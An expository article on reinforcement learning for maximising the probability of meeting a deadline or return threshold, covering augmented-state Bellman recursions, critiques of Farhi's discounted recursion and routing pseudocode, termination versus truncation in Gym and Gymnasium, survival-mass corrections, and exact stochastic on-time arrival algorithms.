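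The recursion follows from splitting success into two cases. The agent either reaches the goal on the next step, or misses it then and reaches it within the remaining steps. Because the value at the goal is 1, a single average of the value over next states covers both cases.

These values are easier to interpret than discounted returns. If V is 0.85, about 850 of 1,000 runs under the best policy should arrive on time, which anyone can check by running the policy. A value near 0 is a warning that the goal is out of reach. As Naderian and colleagues point out, a policy alone gives no such warning, because it returns an action even when the agent cannot reach the goal.

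### More time never hurts the best policy

The probabilities in the table never fall as the budget grows, and this is true in general because an agent with 31 minutes can act as if it had 30. Every run that meets the 30-minute deadline also meets the 31-minute one, so the best policy for 31 minutes does at least as well as the best policy for 30. Naderian and colleagues make the same argument for budgets counted in steps, letting the agent take any action on the extra step.

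The argument works for reaching the goal within b steps but not for reaching it in exactly b steps. Naderian and colleagues give the example of an agent that moves one square at a time on a checkerboard. From a dark square, it can reach a light square only in an odd number of steps, so the probability of being on a light square after exactly b steps can jump up and down as b grows. They first tried learning the exact-step probability and got significantly better results when they switched to the cumulative one.

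If a policy isn't optimal, a larger budget can lower its probability of reaching the goal on time. Naderian and colleagues give an example with three states in a row, numbered 0, 1 and 2, where the agent starts at 0 and the goal is 2. Their deliberately bad policy first moves right to state 1. From there it moves right if one step is left, but left if two steps are left. With a budget of two steps, the agent reaches the goal. With three, it turns back at state 1 and runs out of time, so its probability of success drops from 1 to 0. This can happen only if the policy takes the budget into account and uses it badly. A policy that ignores the budget has the same distribution of arrival times whatever the deadline, so a later deadline can't lower its probability of success.

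A designer could build this property into a neural network so that its estimates never fall as the budget grows. Naderian and colleagues tried this on a simulated car that has to steer to its goal. The constrained network succeeded less than 50% of the time, which was worse than the network without the constraint. A property of the optimal values is therefore not always a useful constraint on a network that is still learning them.

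### Why a deterministic policy is enough

Once the state includes the budget, the agent doesn't need to remember its earlier steps or choose at random. Two travellers at the same junction with the same time left have the same options and the same odds, however they got there. Tossing a coin between two roads gives a weighted average of their on-time probabilities, which cannot exceed the better one. Hou and colleagues prove that some deterministic policy on the augmented states is optimal. They treat the augmented problem as an MDP with a reward of 1 for entering a goal state and 0 for every other transition.

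If every action takes some time, V(s, b) depends only on values for smaller budgets, and taking a maximising action in each augmented state gives an optimal policy. If some actions take no time, choosing a maximising action may not be optimal. Suppose an agent can consult a map instantly and stay where it is. Consulting the map leaves the augmented state unchanged, so it always ties with the best action, and an agent that always breaks the tie by consulting the map never moves. The equation also has false solutions, such as V = 1 for a state with no route to the goal. The correct value is the smallest non-negative solution, which Hou and colleagues find by starting all the probabilities at 0 and updating them until they converge.

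An agent never needs to choose at random to meet a single deadline, but it may need to when there are several requirements. *Percentile Queries in Multi-Dimensional Markov Decision Processes* gives an example with two possible runs, each of which meets a different one of two requirements and fails the other. If each requirement must hold with probability at least one half, the agent has to toss a fair coin to choose between the runs.

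### Any threshold on the return

For the general objective P(G ≥ ρ), the augmented state contains the return still needed. Without discounting, a reward of r reduces this from ρ to ρ − r, and the equation becomes

V(s, ρ) = maxₐ E[V(s′, ρ − r)].

A deadline is the case r = −τ and ρ = −b, where ρ − r = −(b − τ).

With discounting, the return is G = r + γG′, where G′ is the return from the next step on. The condition r + γG′ ≥ ρ is the same as G′ ≥ (ρ − r)/γ, so

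V(s, ρ) = maxₐ E[V(s′, (ρ − r)/γ)].

The discount factor appears in the new target but does not multiply the probability. Discounting makes later rewards contribute less towards the target, but a run that meets the target late still counts as a full success. *Numerical Enclosure for the Optimal Threshold Probability in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (Toyonaga and Nakao, 2000) uses the same update to minimise the probability that the return stays at or below a target.

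A robot that collects empty cans shows why the target has to change along the way. *Minimizing the Outage Probability in a Markov Decision Process* (Corlay and Sibel, 2023) takes this example from a textbook and sets γ = 0.8. When its battery is low, the robot can wait, which earns 0.4 per step and leaves the battery low. It can also search, which earns 0.9 with probability 0.8. With probability 0.2, the battery runs out instead, and the robot loses 1 for being rescued and continues with a full battery. Waiting forever gives a return of exactly 0.4/(1 − 0.8) = 2. Always searching gives 3.18 on average, with some risk of a low return.

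If the robot needs a return above 1.8, it should wait, because waiting guarantees a return of 2. If it needs more than 2.2, waiting from the start always fails, so it has to search. After one successful search, it still needs a return above (2.2 − 0.9)/0.8 = 1.625, so it should stop searching and wait, which secures a total return of 0.9 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.5. If it keeps searching, repeated rescues can still leave it below 2.2.

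Corlay and Sibel's algorithm does not find this policy because it never updates the threshold. It estimates the distribution of returns from each state, grouping similar returns into bins, and chooses the action most likely to exceed the original threshold. For a threshold of 2.2, it chose to search whenever the battery was low. A robot that searches once and then waits after a success does better, although Corlay and Sibel call the algorithm's policy optimal. In the two-leg trip, the same rule would compare each road's travel time from the midpoint with the full 30 minutes. Both roads would seem certain to be on time, so the rule would rank them equally.

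If rewards are never negative, success is certain once the return still needed is 0 or less. Negative rewards remove this guarantee because later losses can bring the total back below the threshold. In a discounted problem with bounded rewards, the outcome is also certain once the return still needed is outside the range of returns still possible.

### Farhi's formulation and its recursion

Farhi presents the augmented state as a way to apply standard reinforcement learning to threshold objectives. The function q*(s, a, ρ) is the highest probability of a return of at least ρ after taking action a in state s. Farhi's recursion for it is

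q*(s, a, ρ) = γ ∫ ∫₀^ρ p(s′, r | s, a) maxₐ′ q*(s′, a′, ρ − r) dr ds′.

The pair (s, ρ) then becomes the state of a new problem. An episode succeeds when the return still needed falls to the lowest possible return, which is 0 if rewards are never negative. Success earns a reward of 1, and everything else earns 0. Farhi claims that solving this problem is equivalent to solving the original one, so that any existing reinforcement learning algorithm can be used. The proof is that the two problems have the same Bellman equation.

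The general idea is sound, but the recursion does not follow from the definition of q* when γ is below 1. The proof of equivalence cannot reveal this, because the same error is in both equations. Comparing the recursion with the correct one shows three differences:

- The recursion multiplies the probability by γ, although no factor belongs there.
- It updates the target to ρ − r instead of (ρ − r)/γ.
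- It leaves out rewards greater than ρ, although with non-negative rewards these guarantee success.

A small example shows the effect of each. Suppose that a process gives a reward of 1 on each of its first two steps and nothing afterwards, and let γ = 0.9. The return is always 1.9, so the probability of reaching a threshold of 1.9 is 1. The recursion gives 0, because after the first reward the target is 0.9 and the integral excludes the second reward of 1. Farhi partly corrects this by replacing negative targets with 0, and the Q-learning algorithm in the paper counts overshooting as success. With that correction, the result is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 instead of 1. A threshold of 1.95 also gives 0.81, although no run can reach it. The return needed after the first step is 0.95/0.9 ≈ 1.06, but the recursion subtracts the reward without dividing by γ and gets 0.95.

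The corrected version computes E[γ^N], where N is the number of steps until the undiscounted rewards add up to ρ, and runs that never reach ρ count as 0. This is the random deadline from the discussion of discounting, applied to a reward target, so it favours speed as well as reliability. An agent with γ = 0.99 would still take the short, less reliable path in the earlier example, even though its state contains the remaining budget.

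The recursion gives the right probabilities if γ is 1, rewards are never negative and overshooting counts as success. Without the correction for overshooting, a single reward must also never exceed what is still needed. Rewards of 0 or 1 with a whole-number threshold meet this condition. Farhi defines the return with γ strictly below 1, so these cases fall outside the paper's stated assumptions.

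Farhi's equations are correct for deadlines. They contain no discount factor γ, and they integrate travel time only up to the remaining budget because a longer travel time means missing the deadline. However, Farhi's learning algorithm for routing puts γ back into its updates.

A factor in front of the probability is legitimate in two situations. One is a change of variables. If the integral runs over the new target ρ′ instead of the reward r, then r = ρ − γρ′ and dr = γ dρ′, so a factor γ appears, but the total probability is unchanged. Farhi's augmented equation would have this form if its transition density used ρ − γρ′ in place of ρ − ρ′.

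The other is a process that can stop at random. Moritz (2014), in *Target Value Criterion in Markov Decision Processes*, studies one that continues after each step with probability β and discounts rewards by a separate factor α. If there is no final payment, the probability of success satisfies

V(s, ρ) = maxₐ E[(1 − β) · 1(r ≥ ρ) + βV(s′, (ρ − r)/α)],

where 1(r ≥ ρ) is 1 if the latest reward reaches the target and 0 otherwise. The factor β is the probability of continuing, and the first term covers a stop right after the reward. The two weights add up to 1, so the value remains a probability. Farhi's recursion has the factor but not the other term.

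The general formulation is easy to correct. The environment updates the target to (ρ − r)/γ, and the learning algorithm uses a discount factor of 1. The augmented problem is then an ordinary MDP, as Farhi claims.

Farhi also treats q* as a curve that shows the "price of reliability": the extra time needed for a higher chance of success, or the chance lost by aiming for a higher return. This helps in choosing a budget before setting out. In general, the curve does not describe the arrival times of any single policy, although Farhi calls it a cumulative distribution function. In the two-leg trip, no policy achieves both the on-time probability of 0.35 for an 18-minute budget and the 0.50 for 25 minutes, because after a 10-minute first leg the former requires the fast road and the latter the slow road.

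### Earlier threshold criteria

The main ideas in this formulation are decades old, although Farhi describes it as novel. In 1993, White published a paper on minimising a threshold probability in discounted MDPs. According to Toyonaga and Nakao, White proved that value iteration over pairs of state and target converges to the optimal probability. Bouakiz and Kebir (1995), in *Target-level criterion in Markov decision processes*, maximised the probability that the discounted return exceeds a target. They characterised the optimal value over an infinite horizon as the largest solution of the dynamic programming equation. Wu and Lin (1999) considered policies that depend on the target. Moritz credits them with proving that an optimal policy exists for a finite horizon and giving sufficient conditions for an infinite-horizon policy to be optimal.

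Work on undiscounted problems is closer to the deadline problem. The objective in Yu, Lin and Yan's 1998 model was already to keep the total cost within a limit. For threshold probability in a shortest-path problem, Ohtsubo (2003) proved that the optimality equation has a unique solution and found an optimal stationary policy, one that applies the same rule at every step. *Optimal threshold probability in undiscounted Markov decision processes with a target set* (2004) extended these results to a more general setting and added a method for improving a policy step by step. In *Stochastic Target Hitting Time and the Problem of Early Retirement*, Boda, Filar and colleagues (2004) combined a threshold with a deadline. Their investor wants to maximise the probability that a fund exceeds a target before retirement, so the best investment depends on current wealth and the time left.

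Hou and colleagues' 2014 paper is the closest precedent, with the same recursion on states and remaining budgets, reward of 1 at the goal and reduction to an ordinary MDP. Farhi cites the transport literature on arriving on time and work that augments the state for other risk measures, but does not cite White, Bouakiz and Kebir, Wu and Lin, Hou and colleagues, or Corlay and Sibel.

Earlier work had also learned such policies from experience. In 2017, Cao, Guo and colleagues proposed a learning method for on-time arrival, and in 2020, Naderian and colleagues trained networks that take the number of remaining steps as an input. Farhi's contribution is best described as a general method for applying existing deep reinforcement learning algorithms to threshold problems, with routing as the test case.

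### The cost of the larger state

The augmented problem has one state for every combination of ordinary state and remaining budget. A network of 1,000 junctions with a 60-minute budget has 61,000 augmented states with time in whole minutes, and about 3.6 million with time in seconds. Many may be unreachable from a given start, but the number of reachable states can still be large. Hou and colleagues generated random MDPs with 10,000 states and costs between 0 and 100. One of their algorithms processed about 3 million groups of augmented states when the budget was a quarter of the lowest expected cost, and about 46 million when it was one and a half times that cost. Farhi also names the larger state space as a limitation.

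If only finitely many travel times are possible, the value is a step function of the budget, so an exact solution can store just the points where it jumps rather than an entry for every minute. At the midpoint of the two-leg trip, the value jumps only at 8 and 15 minutes. But the number of jumps can grow quickly. When Toyonaga and Nakao used this method on a discounted problem with only three states and three actions, the value of one state had 10,857 jumps after eight rounds of value iteration.

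Discounting makes the remaining target harder to store exactly because each step divides it by γ, which keeps producing new values. *Percentile Queries in Multi-Dimensional Markov Decision Processes* connects the exact threshold problem for discounted sums to a long-standing open problem and does not show that any algorithm can always solve the threshold problem. The paper instead rounds the sums and accepts an uncertain answer within an arbitrarily small margin of the threshold.

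Rounding also works for deadlines. Rounding travel times up and the starting budget down gives a probability that is never too high, because the best achievable probability cannot fall as the budget grows. Rounding the other way gives a probability that is never too low. For the two-leg trip with a 28-minute budget and 5-minute steps, cautious rounding reduces the budget to 25 minutes, lengthens the 8-minute road to 10 minutes, and gives 0.50. Optimistic rounding gives 0.85, which is the true value. One-minute steps give the exact answer because all the times in the example are whole minutes.

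Rounding errors also accumulate, so long trips need finer steps. If each of n actions loses up to Δ minutes, the whole trip can lose up to nΔ. A finer grid does not necessarily reduce the largest error, because a budget right at a jump, such as 28 minutes, can still be rounded to the wrong side of it. Moritz therefore measures the area between the upper and lower bounds, which shrinks towards 0 in his numerical examples as the grid gets finer.

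Moritz also spaces the grid points unevenly, using simple bounds on the probability of failure to place them so that this probability changes by roughly equal amounts from one point to the next. This puts more points where a small change in the target matters and fewer where success or failure is almost certain. In his examples, the method needed fewer points than an even grid for comparable accuracy.

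## Success, timeout and dead ends as terminal states

The augmented Bellman equation computes the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it. It can't compute the values at the ends of episodes, so the designer has to supply them. A deadline problem has five cases:

| Situation | Value |
|---|---|
| At the goal with time left | 1 |
| At the goal with the budget exactly used up | 1 |
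| At the goal with the budget overdrawn | 0 |
| Elsewhere with the budget used up or overdrawn | 0 |
| In a dead end, whatever the budget | 0 |

The overdrawn case does not arise in Naderian and colleagues' setting, because each action takes exactly one step and the budget can't go below 0. It arises when travel times vary, because an agent can then set out before the deadline and arrive after it. The fourth row also assumes that every action takes some time. If an instant action could still take the agent to the goal, a budget of exactly 0 would not yet mean failure.

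A designer can end the episode at a dead end or let the clock run down. Both give the dead end a value of 0, because the agent can no longer reach the goal, but the algorithm learns this value faster if the episode ends. If a car crashes with 60 steps left and the episode continues, an algorithm that passes values back one step at a time needs a chain of 60 updates to carry the 0 from the timeout back to the crash. The designer must only end the episode at true dead ends, because the agent will avoid a recoverable state that is labelled as failure.

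Most reinforcement learning software gives every terminal state a value of 0, so the agent has to receive a reward of 1 on the step that reaches the goal. Alternatively, a designer can give no rewards and fix the goal's value at 1. Doing both makes success worth 2, while doing neither makes every value 0, so the agent learns nothing.

### How a wrong value spreads

Many learning algorithms bootstrap, which means that they update the estimate for one state from the estimate for the next. After a step with reward r that leads to state s′, they move the old estimate towards the target

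y = r + γ(1 − d)V(s′),

where d is 1 if s′ is terminal and 0 otherwise. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists bootstrapping across terminal states as the most common mistake in computing returns. Without the factor 1 − d, the algorithm adds the value of a future that doesn't exist. The program usually keeps running and just learns badly, so the textbook supplies a short test that the target equals the reward on every step into a terminal state.

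For a fixed policy, setting a terminal state's value too high by ε raises the value of an earlier state by ε times the probability of ending in that terminal state. The deadline objective has no discounting, which would otherwise shrink this error with each step back from the terminal state. An agent that picks the action with the highest value will also favour actions that lead to the overvalued terminal state.

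In the two-leg trip described earlier, a traveller with 21 minutes arrives on time with probability 0.35 at best. If a late arrival at the destination counted as success, the midpoint would have value 1 with any time left. The first leg leaves either 11 minutes or 1 minute, so the start would also have value 1, and a trip that usually fails would look certain to succeed. The fast and slow roads from the midpoint would also have the same value, so the agent would have no reason to choose the fast one.

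### Late arrivals in Farhi's routing algorithm

Farhi's printed pseudocode for routing contains this error. The algorithm stores Q(i, j, t), an estimate of the on-time probability for a driver at junction i who takes the road to junction j with t minutes left. It fixes Q at 0 for every junction except the destination when t = 0, and at 1 for the destination at every t from 0 up to the maximum budget T. After a road has taken τ minutes, the algorithm computes the new budget

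t′ = max(0, min(T, t − τ))

and moves Q(i, j, t) towards the target γ maxₖ Q(j, k, t′).

If the driver has 3 minutes left and the last road takes 5, t − τ is −2, which the formula raises to 0. The destination's value at 0 is 1, so the target is γ, or 0.99 with Farhi's setting, when it should be 0. Without the discount factor, the target would be 1. Because of the clamp at 0, a driver who arrives 2 minutes late gets the same target as one who takes 3 minutes and arrives exactly on time.

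The clamp does no harm at other junctions, because a driver who runs out of time there gets the fixed value 0. It affects only the last road, so without the discount factor the algorithm maximises the probability of starting that road before time runs out, however long the road takes. The discount factor adds a preference for routes with few roads. Suppose a driver with 3 minutes left can choose between a direct 5-minute road and a route of two 1-minute roads. The direct road gets a value of 0.99 and the other route gets 0.99² = 0.980, so the algorithm chooses the direct road, even though it always makes the driver late.

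Farhi's equations for routing don't have this problem, and the text describes success as arrival within the budget, so the error may be confined to the pseudocode. It probably comes from Farhi's general algorithm for return thresholds. A similar clamp is harmless there if rewards are never negative, because collecting more than enough still counts as success, whereas using more time than the budget allows means arriving late.

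The repair is to test for lateness before clamping:

1. If τ > t, the target is 0 and the episode ends.
2. Otherwise, if j is the destination, the target is 1 and the episode ends.
3. Otherwise, the target is maxₖ Q(j, k, t − τ).

The clamp is then unnecessary. The test should also come before any rounding to the nearest minute, or a road that takes 3.4 minutes will count as on time for a driver with 3 minutes left. A simple check on a finished program is to look at the value of a junction next to the destination when the driver has far less time left than the road needs. The value should be close to 0, but the printed algorithm would give 0.99.

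### When a return threshold has been met

An episode with a return threshold can end in success as soon as the agent has collected enough, but only if later rewards can't be negative. Suppose a player needs to finish a game with at least 10 points, has 11, and must play one more round with a 20% chance of losing 3. The probability of success is 0.8, but stopping the episode early would record it as 1.

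Farhi's rule avoids this mistake by declaring success only once the return still needed has fallen to the lowest possible return. If rewards can be as low as −1 and γ is 0.9, the lowest possible return is −1/(1 − 0.9) = −10, so the agent needs a surplus of 10 before success is certain. If the player can stop after reaching 10 points, declaring success at that point is correct, because the best policy is to stop.

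The rule for non-negative rewards, which declares success as soon as the return reaches its target, fails when each minute adds a reward of −1. With a 30-minute budget, the target is −30 and the return starts at 0, so the rule would declare the trip a success before it began. Under a deadline, the designer can declare failure early, because lost minutes can't be recovered, but can declare success only once the agent reaches the goal.

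### Deadlines and training cutoffs

Running out of time has value 0 only if the deadline is part of the task. Designers also cut training episodes short for practical reasons, such as restarting the agent in a different state. This is called truncation, while reaching a terminal state is called termination. The task could have continued after a truncation, so the algorithm should bootstrap from the value of the last state. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls this distinction the most consequential implementation detail, because a wrong value at each time limit corrupts the updates around it.

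Current practice goes back to Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*. They credit control theory with the idea that the best action can depend on the remaining time, and Harada (1997) with bringing it to reinforcement learning, but found that later work had largely overlooked it. They recommend two different treatments:

- If the time limit is part of the task, the agent observes the remaining time, and the target at the limit is just the last reward.
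- If the limit exists only for training, the agent does not need a clock, and the target at the limit is r + γV(s′), as at any other step.

Pardo and colleagues' Queue of Cars task is a deadline problem. A car is in a queue, 9 slots from its exit, and the only reward is 1 for reaching the exit. At each step, staying in the queue moves the car forward with probability 0.5. Overtaking moves it forward with probability 0.8 but causes a collision with probability 0.1, which ends the episode. The researchers trained agents with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Agents that observed the remaining time adapted their choices to it. The others learned worse strategies, which varied with the random seed.

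The boundary values make the best action depend on the time left. Assume that the car stays where it is in the remaining 10% of overtaking attempts. With one slot to go and one step left, overtaking is better, because it succeeds with probability 0.8 and staying in the queue succeeds with probability 0.5. With two steps left, staying is better, because it gives 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9, while overtaking gives 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.88.

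Suppose a designer treats the deadline as a training cutoff and uses no discounting. The agent then learns the probability of ever reaching the exit. An agent that stays in the queue is certain to reach the exit eventually, so it learns never to overtake. If it has 12 steps for the 9 slots, it arrives on time in 7% of episodes, whereas always overtaking would succeed in 34%.

If the software reports the deadline as a cutoff rather than a terminal state, adding a clock to the state does not solve the problem. The learning target at the last step still includes the estimated value of the state with no time left. Every episode ends in that state, so the agent never observes a later step that could correct the estimate. In a table initialised to 0, the estimate stays at 0, which is correct, but a neural network can output any number.

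An agent without a clock can also go wrong when the algorithm correctly stops bootstrapping at the deadline. Pardo and colleagues show this on a grid where one goal gives a reward of 50 and another gives 20, each move gives −1, staying put gives 0 and episodes last three steps. With a clock, the agent goes to the nearest goal if it can get there in time and otherwise stays put. Without one, it heads for the nearest goal even when it can't get there in time. The algorithm updates a cell's value from the reward alone at the time limit and from the neighbouring cell's value otherwise, so the estimate settles at an average of the two. By their formula, a cell four moves from the larger goal gets a value of at least 12, although no three-step episode can reach that goal from there. Methods that learn from complete returns instead of bootstrapping avoid this error, but without a clock they still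 can't learn a policy that depends on the remaining time.

Adding the remaining time to the input improved PPO's performance and stability on several of 19 simulated control tasks. The effect was larger without discounting, when agents that weren't given the time often became much worse during training. A one-legged robot that was given the time learned to throw itself forward just before the end to gain distance, which is sensible under a real deadline but leads to a fall if the task continues. Pardo and colleagues explain why agents often do well without this input. The limit may be so long that they rarely reach it, they may be able to infer the time from their observations, or strong discounting may hide the problem.

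Other experiments tested bootstrapping at training cutoffs. With it, the one-legged robot learned to hop for at least a million steps from training episodes of only 200 steps. In a task where a ball pushes a cube to one target after another, agents trained in 50-step episodes did far better over 1,000 steps if they had bootstrapped at the cutoff.

Bootstrapping at the cutoff also helped agents that learn from a stored buffer of past experience. Zhang and Sutton had found that larger buffers sharply reduced performance on a grid task. Pardo and colleagues reproduced this result and found that buffer size had almost no effect once the algorithm bootstrapped at the 200-step cutoff. The states where cutoffs occur depend on how the agent behaves, so if the algorithm treats those states as terminal, old experience is misleading about where episodes end under the current policy.

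As an alternative to bootstrapping, *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) lets episodes run past their nominal limit until the missing part of the discounted return is negligible. With γ = 0.99 and rewards of magnitude at most 1, 688 extra steps reduce the error to below 0.1. In a deadline problem, no part of the return is missing, because nothing after the deadline counts.

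### How software reports the end of an episode

Gym, for years the standard interface between learning algorithms and simulated tasks, used to report every ending with a single signal called "done". A separate field recorded whether a time limit was the cause, but many programs ignored it. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* reports that only one of the top four search results for "DQN tutorial" in July 2022 handled time-limit endings correctly. Version 0.26 of Gym and all versions of its successor, Gymnasium, therefore report "terminated" and "truncated" separately. The developers rejected less disruptive designs because old programs would have kept running with the error.

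The Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits* treats a time limit that is part of the task as termination, and says the agent's observation must then include the remaining time. The Farama Foundation's *Source code for gymnasium.wrappers.time_limit* shows that Gymnasium's built-in time limit wrapper instead reports "truncated" when the steps run out, so an algorithm that handles truncation correctly will bootstrap past the deadline. A task with a deadline therefore has to count the time itself and report "terminated" when it runs out.

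Gymnasium also has a tool that adds the current time step to the observation. Pardo and colleagues point out that elapsed time is enough only if the limit never changes, so an agent that trains with several budgets needs the remaining time in its observation.

Other software makes the same distinction in different ways:

- In the robotics library mjlab, a designer marks a condition as a truncation by setting "time_out" to true, as mjlab's *Terminations* explains. A real deadline should not have this setting, despite its name.
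- The function in TensorFlow's *tf_agents.trajectories.truncation* marks the last step of an episode but by default gives it a discount of 1, so that the value of the next state still counts.
- Waymo's driving simulator has separate functions for termination and truncation, and defines termination as an ending after which the remaining cost is 0.
- *rl-triton* (2026), a library that speeds up these calculations on graphics processors, uses a value of 0 after a termination and a value supplied by the user after a truncation.

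OpenEnv, a newer interface for training language-model agents, has gone back to using one signal for the end of an episode. The response format in Hugging Face's *Core API* has a single "done" field, with room for other information in the metadata. One field is enough if every episode ends in success or failure, as in a pure deadline problem. If training also uses cutoffs, the designer has to record them separately. Limits on answer length are a common type of cutoff. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a 256-token limit cut off every attempt before it could earn a score.

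### When failures end episodes

Some algorithms learn from the states an agent reached rather than from rewards, and they can ignore failure entirely. Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Arrive and Survive*, found such an error in contrastive reinforcement learning. This method trains a network to distinguish states that followed a given action from states taken from other runs. A high score for a goal means the agent is likely to reach it after that action. The algorithm chooses each example of a future state by looking ahead a random number of steps, drawn from the same geometric distribution that makes discounting equivalent to a random deadline.

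If the agent falls over after L more steps, the algorithm can choose only among those L steps. Their total probability under the geometric distribution is 1 − γ^L, but the algorithm rescales it to 1, as if the agent had never fallen. At γ = 0.99, this multiplies the weight of a run that fails after 10 steps by 10.5, and that of a run that lasts 500 steps by only 1.007. If the goal accounts for half of the rescaled weight in each run, the algorithm scores both runs 0.5, although the correct values are 0.048 and 0.497.

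Li and colleagues call the lost quantity the survival mass, the probability that the agent has not yet failed at a geometrically distributed random time. They report that, without it, an agent may rush to the goal and crash right afterwards, or it may learn mainly from short, failed runs early in training and never improve on them.

Li and colleagues make two corrections. The first multiplies each run's contribution to the training loss by 1 − γ^L, which cancels the rescaling. The second adds the logarithm of the survival mass to the score the agent uses to choose actions. A small extra network estimates the survival mass from whether past runs lasted beyond a randomly chosen step. The added term has a weight of exactly 1 because the correct value is the survival mass times the rescaled value. Treating failure as a possible future state with its own probability would also solve the problem.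 Li and colleagues decided against this because no one would ask the agent to reach failure as a goal, and because failure follows so many different actions that the contrastive training would need special rules for it.

The corrected method was compared with the original on 12 simulated navigation and walking tasks, with episodes of up to 1,000 steps and five random seeds. With the correction, the average time spent at the goal and the average time before failure rose in all 12 tasks. But the share of episodes in which the agent reached the goal at least once rose in seven tasks and fell in five. The table shows three of these improvements and two of the declines.

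| Task | Steps at goal, original | Steps at goal, corrected | Goal reached, original | Goal reached, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid Goal | 22.2 | 266.4 | 60.9% | 78.5% |
| Humanoid U-Maze | 0.6 | 200.3 | 5.6% | 31.9% |
| Humanoid Big Pitfall | 8.2 | 474.1 | 30.8% | 66.7% |
| Ant Goal | 276.8 | 684.0 | 87.2% | 81.0% |
| Ant Big Maze | 122.1 | 370.5 | 62.4% | 51.8% |

For a deadline of 1,000 steps, the on-time probability is the share of episodes that reach the goal. The correction raised this probability most where the original agent kept falling before it arrived, and lowered it by up to about 10 percentage points elsewhere. This is consistent with the method's objective, which is to maximise discounted time at the goal rather than the chance of arriving once. Falling over after an on-time arrival does not reduce the on-time probability.

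Almost all of the gain came from the added survival term. In a smaller experiment on Humanoid Goal, the agent trained with the original method spent 13.8 steps at the goal. Reweighting the runs raised this to 28.3, adding only the survival term raised it to 288.7, and doing both raised it to 297.0. In the main experiment, the extra network lengthened training by an average of 2.8%.

Li and colleagues made the walking tasks harder by reducing friction and, for the humanoid, weakening some of its motors, so the gains may be smaller where failures are rarer. Their method also treats a run still going at the time limit as if it would have survived any longer period, which can make the survival mass too high. They leave corrections for such censored data to future work.

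## Computing the best policy exactly, and how hard the problem is

If the probabilities are known, a planner can solve the augmented Bellman equation without learning. Transport researchers have developed fast methods for doing this on road networks. The calculation is practical for networks of ordinary size, although the general problem is hard in the complexity-theory sense.

### Putting the updates in order

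In the stochastic on-time arrival problem, each road from junction i to junction j has a known distribution of travel times, p_ij. The driver wants the policy with the highest probability of reaching the destination within a time budget T. Niknami and Samaranayake list the usual assumptions: the distributions stay the same all day, the driver's choices do not affect traffic, and travel times on different roads are independent. A planner can relax the last assumption by making each road's distribution depend on the road before it, which multiplies the computation by the number of roads entering the junction.

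If time comes in equal steps, the equation to solve is

u_i(t) = maxⱼ Σ p_ij(τ) u_j(t − τ), with τ running from the road's shortest travel time up to t.

Here u_i(t) is the highest on-time probability from junction i with t steps left, and u is 1 at the destination.

Fan and Nie solved such equations by successive approximation. Their algorithm starts from a guess for all the values and applies the equation to every junction repeatedly until the values settle. If the guess is 0 everywhere except at the destination, the values after k rounds are the best on-time probabilities for trips of at most k roads. Kobitzsch, Samaranayake and Schieferdecker (2014) point out in *Pruning Techniques for the Stochastic on-time Arrival Problem* that the number of rounds has no finite bound when the network contains cycles, as every road network does, because the best policy may involve driving in a loop.

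A loop can be sensible when a road turns out slower than expected. Suppose a driver at junction A has 11 minutes to reach the destination. The direct road takes 3 or 20 minutes with equal probability. The road to junction B takes 1 minute with probability 0.9 and 4 minutes with probability 0.1, and from B another road reaches the destination in exactly 10 minutes. If the driver gets to B in 1 minute, the 10-minute road is certain to be on time. If it takes 4 minutes, only 7 are left, so the driver should return to A, which takes 1 minute, and take the direct road, which is on time with probability 0.5. This policy succeeds with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. Without turning back, the highest possible probability of success is 0.90.

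Nie and colleagues found a discrete scheme that finishes in a finite number of steps. Samaranayake and colleagues then gave a simpler way to handle cycles, which relies on every road having a minimum travel time. If no road takes less than δ, the values for a budget t depend only on values for budgets of t − δ or less, so the algorithm can start with the smallest budgets and work upwards, computing each value once. The driver in the example returns to A with 6 minutes left instead of 11, which is a different augmented state, so the cycle in the map does not create a cycle among the augmented states. The time step must be no longer than the shortest minimum travel time, or a quick road could appear to take no time.

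### The cost of convolution

The sum in the equation is a convolution. For each possible travel time on the next road, it multiplies the probability of that time by the probability of reaching the goal in the time left, then adds up the products. Computing the sum for a budget of t steps takes up to t multiplications, so computing it for every budget up to T takes about T²/2 per road. The largest network that Niknami and Samaranayake considered has about 71,000 roads. With an hour's budget in one-second steps, that comes to about 6.5 million multiplications per road and 460 billion in all.

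The fast Fourier transform, a standard method for speeding up convolutions, requires both curves in full. In a network with cycles, the curve for the next junction is incomplete because it can depend on values the algorithm is about to compute. Samaranayake and colleagues therefore used zero-delay convolution, which works on blocks of the curve as they become available. The work per road then grows as T log² T instead of T². For 3,600 steps, the two formulas differ by a factor of about 26, though the real saving also depends on constant factors they omit.

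Even with such improvements, Kobitzsch and colleagues report that running times can reach hours on large networks. Ordinary shortest-path software takes less than a millisecond for a whole continent. The researchers tried to narrow this gap by pruning, which restricts the calculation to a small part of the map. They tested it on a San Francisco network with 2,300 junctions, using several sets of measured and artificial travel times.

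The junctions that mattered to the exact solution made up 15% to 56% of the network. Knowing them in advance would have shortened the sequence of updates by a factor of only 1.3 to 4.0, so larger savings require dropping junctions that matter slightly. One method kept only the route with the shortest mean time and the shortest routes onward after a single wrong turn. It usually worked well, especially for generous budgets, but was not always accurate enough. Kobitzsch and colleagues say that pruning can speed up the calculation by several orders of magnitude with little loss of quality. They mostly counted convolutions rather than measuring running times, because running times depend heavily on how a program is written.

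With the measured travel times, a driver had to allow 1.73 times the journey time on empty roads to have a 0.75 probability of being on time, and 3.86 times the empty-road time to be certain of it.

### Choosing the whole route in advance

Some travellers must fix their route before they leave. Finding the best fixed route is harder than finding the best policy, and Niknami and Samaranayake write that no polynomial-time algorithm is known for general travel-time distributions. Ordinary shortest-path algorithms work because every part of a best route is itself a best route. This can fail with a deadline, because the best way to continue from a junction depends on the time already spent, while a fixed route must continue the same way every time. In the two-leg trip described earlier, the best fixed route is on time with probability 0.70 and the best policy with probability 0.85.

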